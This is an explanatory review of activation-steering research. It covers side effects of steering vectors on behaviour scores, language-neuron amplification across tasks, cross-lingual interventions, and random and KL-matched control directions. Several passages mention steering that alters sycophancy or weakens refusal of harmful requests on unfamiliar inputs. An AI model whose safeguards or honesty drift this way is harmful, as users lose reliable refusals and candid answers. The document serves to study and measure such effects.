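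For every working vector, they found a range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, meaning that its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and it kept a minimum share of unrepeated content. The side effects therefore appeared in text that would pass an ordinary fluency check, except with three Gemma-3-4B vectors that exceeded their limits.

They then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples each, and had the judge score every answer on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model. For each prompt they fitted a straight line to the scores, then averaged the slopes:

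effect of i on j = (average slope of score j) × (width of the strength range for i)

For example, if empathy rises by 6 points per unit of relative strength and the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the effect is 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 points. This is the change from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering, so steering in only one direction would produce about half of it.

Significant effects appeared in 33% of the tested pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. That is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 4. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in unrequested suggestions, caused by steering towards clear explanations of policy.

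Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the effects come from the content of the vectors rather than from disturbance in general. But the control covered just six pairs of vector and behaviour with one random seed, compared with thousands of pairs in the main experiment.

Many of the thirty significant side effects are versions of the same change rather than separate problems. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the effects. It ranges from short, minimal answers to elaborate ones with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions. Steering towards minimal answers predictably reduced the use of examples, by 0.92 points.

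Overlap between rubrics does not fully explain the pattern, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered text explained only 9 to 10% of their variance. Removing the direct influence of answer length from the judge's scores did not eliminate the pattern either. After Ong and colleagues subtracted the pattern, roughly half of the significant effects kept most of their size, so elaboration explains only part of the results.

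### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

A side effect can also change sign when the steered and measured behaviours swap roles. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. The three models had 39, 95 and 53 such pairs. When Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts in half, both signs stayed the same in both halves at least 95% of the time.

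Cosine similarity is a common way to guess whether two vectors will interfere, but it cannot predict differences between A's effect on B and B's effect on A because it is the same in both directions. If A raises B by 0.3 and B lowers A by 0.3, any symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both effects, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is zero.

The signs can differ because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the direction along which its score changes fastest. Suppose the steering vectors are A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. A's score rises by 1 per unit along the first axis and falls by 1 per unit along the second, while B's score rises by 0.5 per unit along either axis. Both vectors work as intended, since A raises its own score by 1 and B raises its own by 0.7. A also raises B's score by 0.5, but B lowers A's score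 by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2) despite the positive similarity.

Cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction, which some researchers use as a safety check, had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. A vector at nearly a right angle to that direction can still change how often a model refuses.

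### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they trained a linear probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score for each behaviour j from the activations at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the ones at the steering layer. The forecast for steering vector vᵢ is

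predicted effect of i on j = rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

W propagates the intervention forward through the network, and the probe estimates the resulting change in the score. Swapping i and j changes the calculation, so the two predicted changes can have opposite signs.

The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for held-out steering vectors. Whitening adjusts cosine similarity for directions in which activations already vary a lot. The last two rows are reference points that require measurements from steered models.

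| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but falls well short of the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations drop to between 0.22 and 0.30.

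Ong and colleagues emphasise how well the forecast predicts the signs of effects. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75% of cases on its own top tenth, a difference too small to rule out chance. Although cosine similarity is symmetric, it can still get most signs right because opposite-signed pairs are a minority.

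The forecast is worse at finding the large effects. The effects it ranked in the top tenth included only 18 to 23% of those that were actually in the largest tenth. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed by any vector worked better, but that requires a matrix that has already been measured. The forecast could help an experimenter decide which behaviours to test first, but it would be risky to skip a test because the forecast predicted no effect.

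That caution matters most for safety, because a model can keep its abilities while its safety changes. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports that several kinds of steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% on average, but changed social behaviours such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements, much more. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reports that steering reduced needless refusals without harming general abilities or the refusal of harmful requests on standard tests, but the models' safeguards became less reliable on inputs unlike those in the tests.

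## One intervention tested on language modelling, classification and translation

Two studies may disagree about side effects because they used different interventions rather than different tests. Rahmanisa and colleagues removed this uncertainty by applying one intervention, amplifying language-specific neurons, to text prediction, multiple-choice questions and translation. They used two sizes of each of three model families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and SeaLLMs-v3 (1.5 and 7 billion), which was trained mainly for Southeast Asian languages. The effects ranged from large gains to large losses, depending on the task, the language of the neurons and the wording of the prompt.

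### Finding and amplifying the neurons

The first step was to run each model on 30,000 words of text in each of 18 languages, from English and Chinese to Quechua and Haitian Creole. The text came from the development set of FLORES-200, a collection of parallel sentences in about 200 languages. For every neuron, Rahmanisa and colleagues estimated the probability that its output is positive on a token of each language. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives shares sₖ that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares measures how widely the neuron's activity spreads across languages:

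entropy = −Σ sₖ log sₖ

Suppose there are only three languages. A neuron that is active on 60% of Indonesian tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other two has shares of about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and an entropy of 0.28. A neuron that is active on 20% of tokens in all three has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum. The researchers first set aside neurons that were rarely active in any language, then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy.

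This gave very different numbers of neurons for different languages. Qwen2.5-7B had 30 for English, 56 for Indonesian, 109 for French and 1,085 for Tamil. Amplification fixes all of these neurons at a high value, so the Tamil intervention changed 36 times as many neurons as the English one. Some of the differences between languages may therefore come from the number of neurons changed.

To check that the neurons influence the output language, the researchers used unfinished sentences such as "Madrid is the capital city of". They compared the probabilities of the answer in two languages and counted a success whenever amplification made the answer in the intended language more likely relative to the other. Amplification succeeded 92% of the time on average across the three small models, but this is a weak test because the model could still favour the other language. In one example, amplifying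 Dutch neurons moved the Dutch word for Spain from rank 18 to rank 3, but the English word still had a probability of 61%, down from 76%.

### Predicting text and choosing answers

An experimenter can run an Indonesian test with the Indonesian neurons amplified (own-language amplification) or with those of another language amplified (other-language amplification). The next table gives the average change in accuracy for each, in percentage points. In XCOPA, the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event, and in XWinograd, it chooses which of two options an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Include-lite consists of exam questions with four options.

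| Model | XCOPA, own / other | XWinograd, own / other | Include-lite, own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.04 / −1.69 | +0.17 / −3.38 | +0.16 / −0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.22 / −5.98 | −0.03 / −7.19 | +0.26 / −0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.07 / −1.43 | +0.15 / −3.38 | +0.25 / −1.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.13 / −2.24 | +0.29 / −5.46 | +0.87 / −0.77 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | −0.18 / −3.18 | −0.76 / −6.83 | +1.02 / +0.54 |
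| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | −0.44 / −5.49 | +1.27 / −6.71 | +0.38 / −0.11 |

Own-language amplification did little on any of the three benchmarks. Other-language amplification did clear harm on XWinograd and XCOPA but hardly any on Include-lite.

Some of the small gains are hard to interpret. XWinograd has only 83 French questions, so one answer changes the French score by 1.2 points and the six-language average by 0.2. Rahmanisa and colleagues also point to own-language gains on XCOPA in low-resource languages (those with little available text), particularly in the SeaLLMs models. But the unsteered 7-billion-parameter version scored 50.0% in Quechua and 50.8% in Estonian, about the same as guessing, so a rise of a point or two is weak evidence of better reasoning.

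The averages also hide exceptions. Some models did better on Include-lite in Indonesian when Malay neurons were amplified, or in Malay when Indonesian neurons were amplified, and amplifying Russian neurons raised the small Qwen model's XWinograd score in Chinese.

Perplexity on FLORES test sentences followed a similar pattern. Amplifying a language's own neurons modestly lowered perplexity in most languages, as steering can when it corrects a mismatch between the model and the text. Amplifying another language's neurons tended to raise it. Similarity between languages predicted the size of the change poorly. In Gemma 2 9B, amplifying French neurons lowered perplexity on English text, but amplifying Indonesian neurons for Malay text, or the reverse, did not lower it.

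Perplexity rose more in the smaller models, while XWinograd accuracy generally fell more in the larger ones. An experimenter who ran only one of these tests could therefore conclude that larger models withstand the intervention better or worse than smaller ones, depending on the test.

### Measuring translation with BLEU and COMET

BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation by counting shared words and short phrases. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

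BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c the output length. With shares of 0.60, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.12, BLEU is 26.6. If the output is also 10% shorter than the reference, B is 0.895 and BLEU drops to 23.8. Testers normally pool the counts over the whole test set before calculating the score.

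A good translation that uses different words from the reference gets a low BLEU score. Standard BLEU also relies on spaces to separate words, but Japanese, Chinese and Thai are written without them. This probably explains why Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.05 into Japanese even when the prompt named the language. The spBLEU variant splits text into learned subword pieces, so it works across scripts.

COMET is a neural network that estimates how people would rate a translation. Its inputs are the source sentence, the translation and the reference, all encoded by a model trained on many languages. It can therefore give credit for an accurate paraphrase, but it may also give partial credit for an accurate translation into the wrong language.

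Neither score separates the choice of language from the quality of the translation. Suppose a model would score 25 BLEU if it always wrote in the right language, but it does so for only 5% of sentences, and its other outputs share no words with the references. All four shares are then a twentieth of what they would otherwise be, and BLEU is about 1.25. An intervention could raise the score from 1.25 to 25 by making the model always choose the right language, without improving the quality of its translations.

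The opposite failure, text in the right language with the wrong meaning, is also possible. In one sample, Qwen2.5-0.5B was asked to translate a sentence about Stanford scientists and a new diagnostic tool into Malay. With the Malay neurons amplified, the model instead wrote about tenth-grade pupils in Jakarta who were pleased with their performance. A language classifier could still accept this output as Malay, or as the closely related Indonesian.

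*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports output language and translation quality separately. The researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B in one language to translate an English sentence, while steering it towards a different language with sparse-autoencoder features. They tested the combinations of 20 languages and used a classifier to identify the language of each output. The table gives results for an autoencoder they trained on multilingual text.

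| Layer steered | Outputs in the intended language | spBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.2% | 4.4 | 39.8 |
| 13 | 58.2% | 16.1 | 66.3 |
| 15 | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| 19 | 24.1% | 23.4 | 68.7 |
| 25 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 11.3 |

Layers 6 and 15 were almost equally good at switching the language, but spBLEU was five times as high at layer 15. It was slightly higher at layer 19, although fewer than a quarter of the outputs there were in the intended language. The quality scores probably leave out most of the outputs in other languages, because an spBLEU of 23 over all outputs would require the outputs in the intended language to match the references almost perfectly. Layer 13 scored highest on language, layer 19 on spBLEU and layer 15 on COMET.

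The researchers found the same trade-off when they compared autoencoders. At layer 15, using one trained only on English produced the intended language slightly more often (60.9%) but gave lower spBLEU (21.0) and COMET (71.6) scores.

They also propose a way to choose the layer before running any steering experiments, by finding layers where the language vectors are as similar as they are distinct. For Llama, this method selected layers 13 to 15, which agrees with the table. For Gemma-2-9B, it selected layers 14 and 23, but only 24% of outputs were in the intended language at layer 23, compared with 54% at layer 14. The method narrows the search, but experimenters still have to test the layers it selects.

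### How naming the language changes the result

Rahmanisa and colleagues tested translation out of English with two prompts. One named the target language, as in "Translate from English to Indonesian". The other asked for a translation "into the target language" without naming it. The next table shows BLEU averaged over 16 target languages under own-language amplification, which here means amplifying the target language's neurons.

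| Model | Not named, unsteered | Not named, amplified | Named, unsteered | Named, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 10.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 1.7 | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 0.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 12.7 |

When the language was not named, amplifying its neurons raised BLEU in 79 of 96 model-language combinations, and the average change across all 96 was a gain of 5.2 points. When the language was named, amplification raised BLEU in only 30 combinations, and the average change was a loss of 0.4 points. In all six models, just naming the language gave a higher average BLEU than amplifying its neurons without naming it.

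(Four rows of the published results appear to have the wrong language labels. The figures given for Haitian Creole, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese match those for Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Chinese in the paper's appendix. This doesn't affect the averages.)

The measured benefit can depend heavily on whether the prompt names the target language. When Qwen2.5-7B translated into Indonesian, amplification raised BLEU by 23.88 points, from 1.13 to 25.01, if the prompt omitted the language, but by only 2.15 points, from 21.29 to 23.44, if the prompt named it. Even so, the steered model scored higher without the name than the unsteered model did with it.

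When Gemma 2 9B translated into French, amplification raised BLEU from 0.57 to 4.54 if the prompt did not name French. The unsteered model scored 41.90 when the prompt named French, and with that prompt, amplification lowered the score to 37.71.

The prompt that doesn't name the target language is a reasonable test of whether the neurons can control the output language. But anyone who wants a translation can name the target language, so a claim that an intervention helps translation should rest on the comparison where the prompt names it.

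A better prompt also reduced the apparent benefit of steering in a study of text generation. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had four models write labelled examples in 11 languages, many of them low-resource. One kind of steering vector represented the target language, and another represented the difference between human-written sentences and machine back-translations of them. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the examples and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on human-written test data.

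Across models and layers, the language vectors raised F1 by an average of 2.6 points when the prompt contained no examples and 2.0 points when it contained human-written ones. The corresponding gains for the second kind of vector were 2.8 and 1.9 points. Steering still helped on average with the better prompt, unlike amplification in the translation test.

These gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because Cegin and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of four strengths for each language, task and layer. When they used one strength per layer instead, early-layer steering with the second kind of vector beat the prompt without examples in 80% of cases, down from 98%.

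An LLM judge, however, rated the steered examples slightly lower on average for fluency, for matching their labels and for being in the right language. For Llama 3.1 70B with early-layer language steering, all three ratings fell by about 10%, even though the classifiers trained on that model's examples improved. The judge's scores would therefore have been a poor substitute for training the classifiers. Cegin and colleagues suggest that greater variety makes somewhat noisier examples more useful for training.

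### Why the tasks respond differently

The simplest explanation for the language-neuron results is that the intervention mainly selects a language. This would explain why own-language amplification does little on the choice tests, where the input already establishes the language, and why it greatly improves translation only when the prompt does not specify the language.

It also predicts no gain where the model would have picked the right language anyway, and Russian is the one such case. In a sample where the prompt didn't name a language, unsteered Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote in Russian. Its BLEU with this prompt was 5.22 into Russian and less than 1 into every other language. Amplifying the Russian neurons lowered the Russian score to 4.28.

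Selection was less reliable for low-resource languages. In the same set of samples, the small Qwen model produced text that it labelled as Yoruba when the researchers amplified the neurons for Haitian Creole or Swahili. Rahmanisa and colleagues count low-resource languages among those that benefited. BLEU for translation into Haitian Creole rose from 0.55 to 1.02 in that model, but at such low scores, a few shared names or numbers could account for the increase. Running a language classifier on all the outputs would show how much of each gain came from selection.

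Scoring rules also explain part of the pattern. In Gemma 2 9B, own-language amplification slightly raised the average score on all three choice tests, but it lowered BLEU in 12 of 16 languages when the language was named. A choice score changes only if a different option becomes the top-scoring one, while BLEU can change with any word of a long output.

*Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced INCLINE, a method that tries to make a model process other languages more like English. For each language and layer, it learns a matrix W that maps the activation at the end of a sentence to the activation at the end of its English translation. At run time, it adds Wh, scaled by α, to the activation h of the prompt's last token.

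Sun and Moens (2026), in *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion*, replaced the separate matrices with a single one, made by discarding the learned matrices furthest from the mean and averaging the rest. Both studies also adapted Inference-Time Intervention and contrastive activation addition to push models towards English. The table gives changes from the unsteered model, in accuracy points for the first three benchmarks and BLEU points for FLORES. XStoryCloze measures how often a model picks the right ending to a short story. The 2024 results come from one model, BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, and the 2026 results are averages over four.

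| Study and method | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | XWinograd | FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Inference-Time Intervention | −0.7 | +1.4 | −8.8 | −43.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, contrastive activation addition | +2.3 | +3.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, INCLINE | +3.6 | +5.0 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Sun and Moens, Inference-Time Intervention | +2.0 | −8.3 | −8.0 | −0.2 |
| Sun and Moens, contrastive activation addition | +2.1 | −9.8 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
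| Sun and Moens, INCLINE | +0.8 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.3 |
| Sun and Moens, single matrix | +4.2 | +1.4 | +5.1 | +2.5 |

In the 2024 study, Inference-Time Intervention barely changed XCOPA accuracy but cut BLEU from 46.09 to 2.85. The model was translating into English, the language the intervention favoured, so the drop probably didn't come from pushing the model towards the wrong language. Wang and colleagues suspect that changing every token position disturbs the model too much, but BLEU rose with contrastive activation addition, which also changed every position.

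In the 2026 results, the two older methods lowered scores by 5 to 10 points on XStoryCloze and XWinograd but by less than one BLEU point on FLORES, which doesn't support a general rule that translation is more fragile. The models differed between the studies, and the intervention strengths probably did too, so a method with the same name was not quite the same intervention in each.

The size of a gain also depends on where the test sentences come from. INCLINE's gain on FLORES grew from 2.1 to 4.9 points when Wang and colleagues learned the matrices from the FLORES development set instead of news and web text. They credit the quality of the professional translations, but similarity between the development and test sentences may also have helped. Rahmanisa and colleagues also used FLORES text to find their neurons, so their perplexity and translation results could be less favourable on other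 material.

An intervention can clearly improve average accuracy and still introduce many new errors. Sun and Moens compared their single matrix with INCLINE on 360 XCOPA questions. The matrix corrected 66 of INCLINE's errors and introduced 41 new ones, so nearly a third of the answers changed between right and wrong. The net gain was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of about ±5.6.

The unsteered score also limits how far a result can rise or fall, which is the main reason larger models lost more points on XWinograd. Guessing scores 50% on this two-option test, so Qwen2.5-0.5B, with an unsteered average of 63.3%, could fall 13.3 points before reaching chance, while Qwen2.5-7B, at 77.1%, could fall 27.1. Other-language amplification lowered their scores by 3.38 and 7.19 points respectively, about a quarter of the available range in each case. Across all six models, the loss was between 25%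 and 30% of that range.

Sun and Moens report that their method raised average accuracy on XWinograd from 43.6% for the unsteered models to 48.7%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the gain could come from better formatting.

How far a score could rise or fall doesn't fully explain how much it changed. When no language was named, Gemma 2 9B had more room to improve in French than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet gained far less. On Include-lite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.0%, 33 points above the chance level of 25%. That left it further to fall than on XWinograd, but other-language amplification lowered its score by only 0.17 points.

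The answer format might explain that last result. If the model answered Include-lite with a letter but chose between whole sentences on XCOPA and XWinograd, a push towards another language would have had less text to affect in Include-lite. Rerunning the XCOPA questions with lettered options would test this without changing the neurons, the model or the knowledge required.

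## Control directions that separate a learned effect from mere disturbance

A steered model can lose accuracy because of what its steering vector encodes, or because adding any vector of that size would have disturbed it. A comparison with the unsteered model can't distinguish these causes. In the language-neuron experiments, amplifying another language's neurons served as a partial control, but this often changed a different number of neurons. A control direction allows a closer comparison because it matches the steering vector in a chosen respect, such as length, but lacks its intended content.

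### Random vectors of equal length

To build the simplest control, the experimenter draws a random number for each dimension of the activation from a normal distribution, then rescales the resulting vector z to the length of the steering vector v:

r = ‖v‖ × z/‖z‖

They add r at the same layer and token positions, with the same coefficient, and repeat the test.

A random vector is very probably almost perpendicular to the steering vector. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from models, includes a proof that this holds for any given concept vector in a high-dimensional space. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for the 5,120-dimensional activations of Qwen3-14B.

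If the steering vector has a much larger effect than many random vectors of the same length, something about its direction explains the effect, not its length. But that something need not be the intended concept. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, the vectors that favoured an answer letter also had far larger effects than random ones.

Random vectors must be as long as the learned vectors they are compared with, because beating a much shorter random vector would show little. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares learned vectors with random vectors of length 1 and with random vectors rescaled to match the learned ones. With matched lengths, the average score on maths problems in 12 languages was 65.87 using each language's own vector and 62.43 using random vectors.

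Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, dealt with the same problem when comparing learned vectors. They made several vectors for each behaviour by changing the instructions in the prompt, then tested how well each vector worked under other instructions. They measured the slope of a line relating the margin between two answers to the steering coefficient. Doubling a vector's length roughly doubles this slope, even though the direction is unchanged. They therefore rescaled every vector to the length of the one made with the ordinary prompt. Rescaling discards the information in the original length, which reflects how far apart the two groups of examples lie.

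A random direction is also a poor control if another part of the intervention has learned the task. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trained a function that sets the steering strength separately at each token and layer. With these trained strengths, even random directions could steer the models on several tasks, though usually less well than learned directions, so the strengths must have carried some information about the task.

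### Shuffled labels and reversed vectors

A shuffled-label control uses the same examples as the steering vector. For each contrastive pair, the experimenter tosses a coin and swaps the positive and negative examples if it lands heads. The average is then

v_shuffled = (1/N) Σ εᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where each εᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The differences partly cancel, so this vector is usually shorter than the original. Raj rescales it to the same length.

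The shuffled-label control uses the same examples, layer and extraction method as the learned vector, but shuffles the labels. If the learned vector does much better than the shuffled ones, its effect doesn't come merely from the kind of text in the examples. But shuffling removes every systematic difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If all the positive examples are also longer, the learned vector can do better by encoding length.

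The reversed vector is −v. Let e₊ be the change in a score when the experimenter adds v, and e₋ the change when they subtract it. These can be split into two parts:

signed part = (e₊ − e₋)/2

common part = (e₊ + e₋)/2

A general disturbance that does the same harm in either direction affects only the common part, the average of the two changes. Li and Kasneci's self-awareness vector changed the larger Qwen model's TriviaQA accuracy by +1.1 points in one direction and −9.5 in the other. The common part is a loss of 4.2 points, and the signed part, half the difference between the changes, is 5.3 points. This kind of disturbance could therefore explain some of the loss but not the difference between the directions.

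Reversing the learned direction is a weak test of whether an effect is specific to that direction. At small strengths, almost any vector, even a random one, has roughly opposite effects when reversed. An effect that is only a preference for one answer letter would also reverse.

### Random vectors with equal KL divergence

A random vector may disturb the output much less than a learned vector of the same length. Experimenters can correct for this by matching the KL divergence the vectors cause on prompts unrelated to the target. They first measure the average divergence the learned vector causes on these prompts. For each random direction, they then search for the coefficient that causes the same divergence, and fix it before looking at any score of interest.

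Raj used 48 prompts about other behaviours, measured the divergence at the next token, and accepted a match within 10%. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, measured it over 16 tokens on neutral prompts and accepted values from 0.09 to 0.11. They derive what the match achieves from the Fisher formula. For small interventions with a divergence of K,

change in behaviour score ≈ √(2K) × (v · g)/√(vᵀFv)

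Here g is the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. When K is fixed, vectors differ only in how much they change the behaviour relative to how much they disturb the output.

If the learned vector has a larger effect than random directions matched to it on divergence, a larger overall disturbance doesn't explain the difference. But the match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens, and some random directions may not reach the required divergence. On one of Raj's four models, 18% of attempts to find a match failed.

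### Controls for side effects

Most studies use control directions to test the target effect, but the same runs can also test a side effect. Suppose an experimenter steers a model with a learned direction and with 20 random directions, matched to the learned one first in length and then in KL divergence. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Target behaviour | Exam accuracy | KL on unrelated prompts |
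|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| Learned vector | 55% | 64% | 0.10 |
| Random, equal length (average) | 31% | 68% | 0.04 |
| Random, equal KL (average) | 33% | 65% | 0.10 |

The learned vector lowers accuracy by 6 points, while random vectors of equal length lower it by 2, so 4 of the 6 points seem to depend on the learned direction. If the random vectors had also lowered accuracy by 6 points, the loss would not be specific to that direction.

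However, the learned vector also disturbs unrelated predictions more. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, the random vectors need about √(0.10/0.04) = 1.58 times the strength to match the learned vector's divergence. At that strength they cause a 5-point drop, so only 1 point of the learned vector's drop depends on its direction. Matching the divergence hardly changes the estimate of the target effect, because the learned vector adds 25 points and the random vectors add 1 to 3.

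The averages don't show whether that last point is more than chance. Luo and colleagues calculate a p-value by counting random directions:

p = (1 + number of random directions with an effect at least as large)/(1 + number of random directions)

If 7 of the 20 control directions cause a loss of at least 6 points at equal KL, p is 8/21 = 0.38, so the learned direction's loss is about what one would expect from any disturbance of that size. Users still get a model that scores 6 points lower, but the control helps identify the likely remedy. Intervening less strongly or at another layer may reduce a general disturbance, while a loss that depends on the direction is a reason to look for unintended content in the examples.

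*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a control using random directions for a language model answering medical questions. When the researchers removed the component of each activation along a direction associated with one type of failure, accuracy on 300 questions fell by 3.9 points. Removing any one of 10 random directions lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points, and on average accuracy rose slightly. The researchers interpret this difference as evidence that the damage is specific to the failure-associated direction.

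The evidence is limited because with 10 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. The interventions may also differ in size. Removing a direction changes an activation only by its component along that direction, which for a random direction in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d of the activation's length. If the component along the failure direction was larger, removing it changed the activation more than removing a random direction did.

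Sometimes the control fails to separate even the target effect from disturbance. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, compared learned directions with 100 random ones of the same length and found no significant difference in any of eight combinations of model and direction. In the combination with the largest gap, the learned direction reduced the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087, three quarters as much. With only 50 items per type of bias, the test can't show that the two effects are equal.

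### Why one random direction is not enough

A single random vector can have a clear effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, to change how many of the main events altered relationships between characters. For the control, they drew one random vector, removed its component along the steering direction and scaled it to the steering vector's length. They generated 100 stories per condition at each of six strengths, and another language model labelled the events.

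The table shows the average share of social events at the two highest strengths. The last column counts stories at a strength of 32 that the labelling model flagged as degenerate, flagged as repetitive, or found to contain no events. A story can appear in more than one count.

| Condition | Social events, strength 16 | Social events, strength 32 | Degenerate / repetitive / no events |
|---|---|---|---|
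| Unsteered | 39.5% | 41.0% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Towards social events | 56.6% | 67.1% | 5 / 8 / 7 |
| Away from social events | 15.1% | 8.3% | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Random vector | 32.9% | 33.2% | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The random vector lowered the share by 6.6 points at a strength of 16 (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2) and by 7.8 points at 32 (2.7 to 12.9). These intervals cover the variation between stories, not between random vectors. Both results come from the same vector, so the second is not independent evidence about random vectors in general. Another vector might have raised the share, and Jung and colleagues warn that one random direction is a limited control.

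The choice of baseline also changes the apparent size of the effects. At a strength of 16, steering towards social events adds 17.1 points compared with no steering, but 23.7 compared with the random vector. Steering away from them removes 24.4 points compared with no steering, but 17.8 compared with the random vector. A study that reports only the difference from a random vector therefore leaves out the 6.6-point drop that the random vector itself causes.

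The loss of quality depended on the direction. Steering towards social events produced several broken stories at a strength of 32 and lowered the average number of events from 9.1 to 6.6, while the random vector left it at 8.9. But one random vector is too few to tell how unusual this damage is. Ong and colleagues' random control had a similar weakness because it was drawn from a single seed.

### How SteerCheck compares 960 control directions

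Luo and colleagues' audit, SteerCheck, tested a contrastive vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They built the vector from 128 pairs of examples and added it at layer 28. The score was the difference in logits between the two possible answers to each question. They fixed the tests and pass marks in advance, then compared the vector with 320 control directions from each of three families, all matched on KL divergence.

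The three families of control directions were isotropic directions, which were ordinary random vectors; random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most; and sign-randomized directions, which came from shuffled labels. Luo and colleagues drew 320 directions from each family because, with only 100, the smallest possible p-value after correction for three comparisons would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, and their test required a value below 0.01.

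The learned vector raised the score by 4.23. After the audit, Luo and colleagues regenerated all 960 directions from the saved random seed and measured each one's cosine similarity with the learned vector.

| Control family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Draws that beat the learned vector | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
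| Main activation dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The isotropic directions were almost all nearly perpendicular to the learned vector, as theory predicts. The learned vector beat them, which shows that it does better than directions unrelated to it, but not that it is the only direction that works. The isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the learned effect. Since a random direction and its reverse are equally likely, effects that change sign when the direction is reversed would average to zero. Part of the rise must therefore come from disturbance that shifts the score the same way whatever the sign.

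Many of the sign-randomized directions were partial copies of the learned vector or its reverse. In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference d, any set of random signs gives a multiple of d, so the cosine is always 1 or −1. More generally, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u)/rms(‖dᵢ‖)

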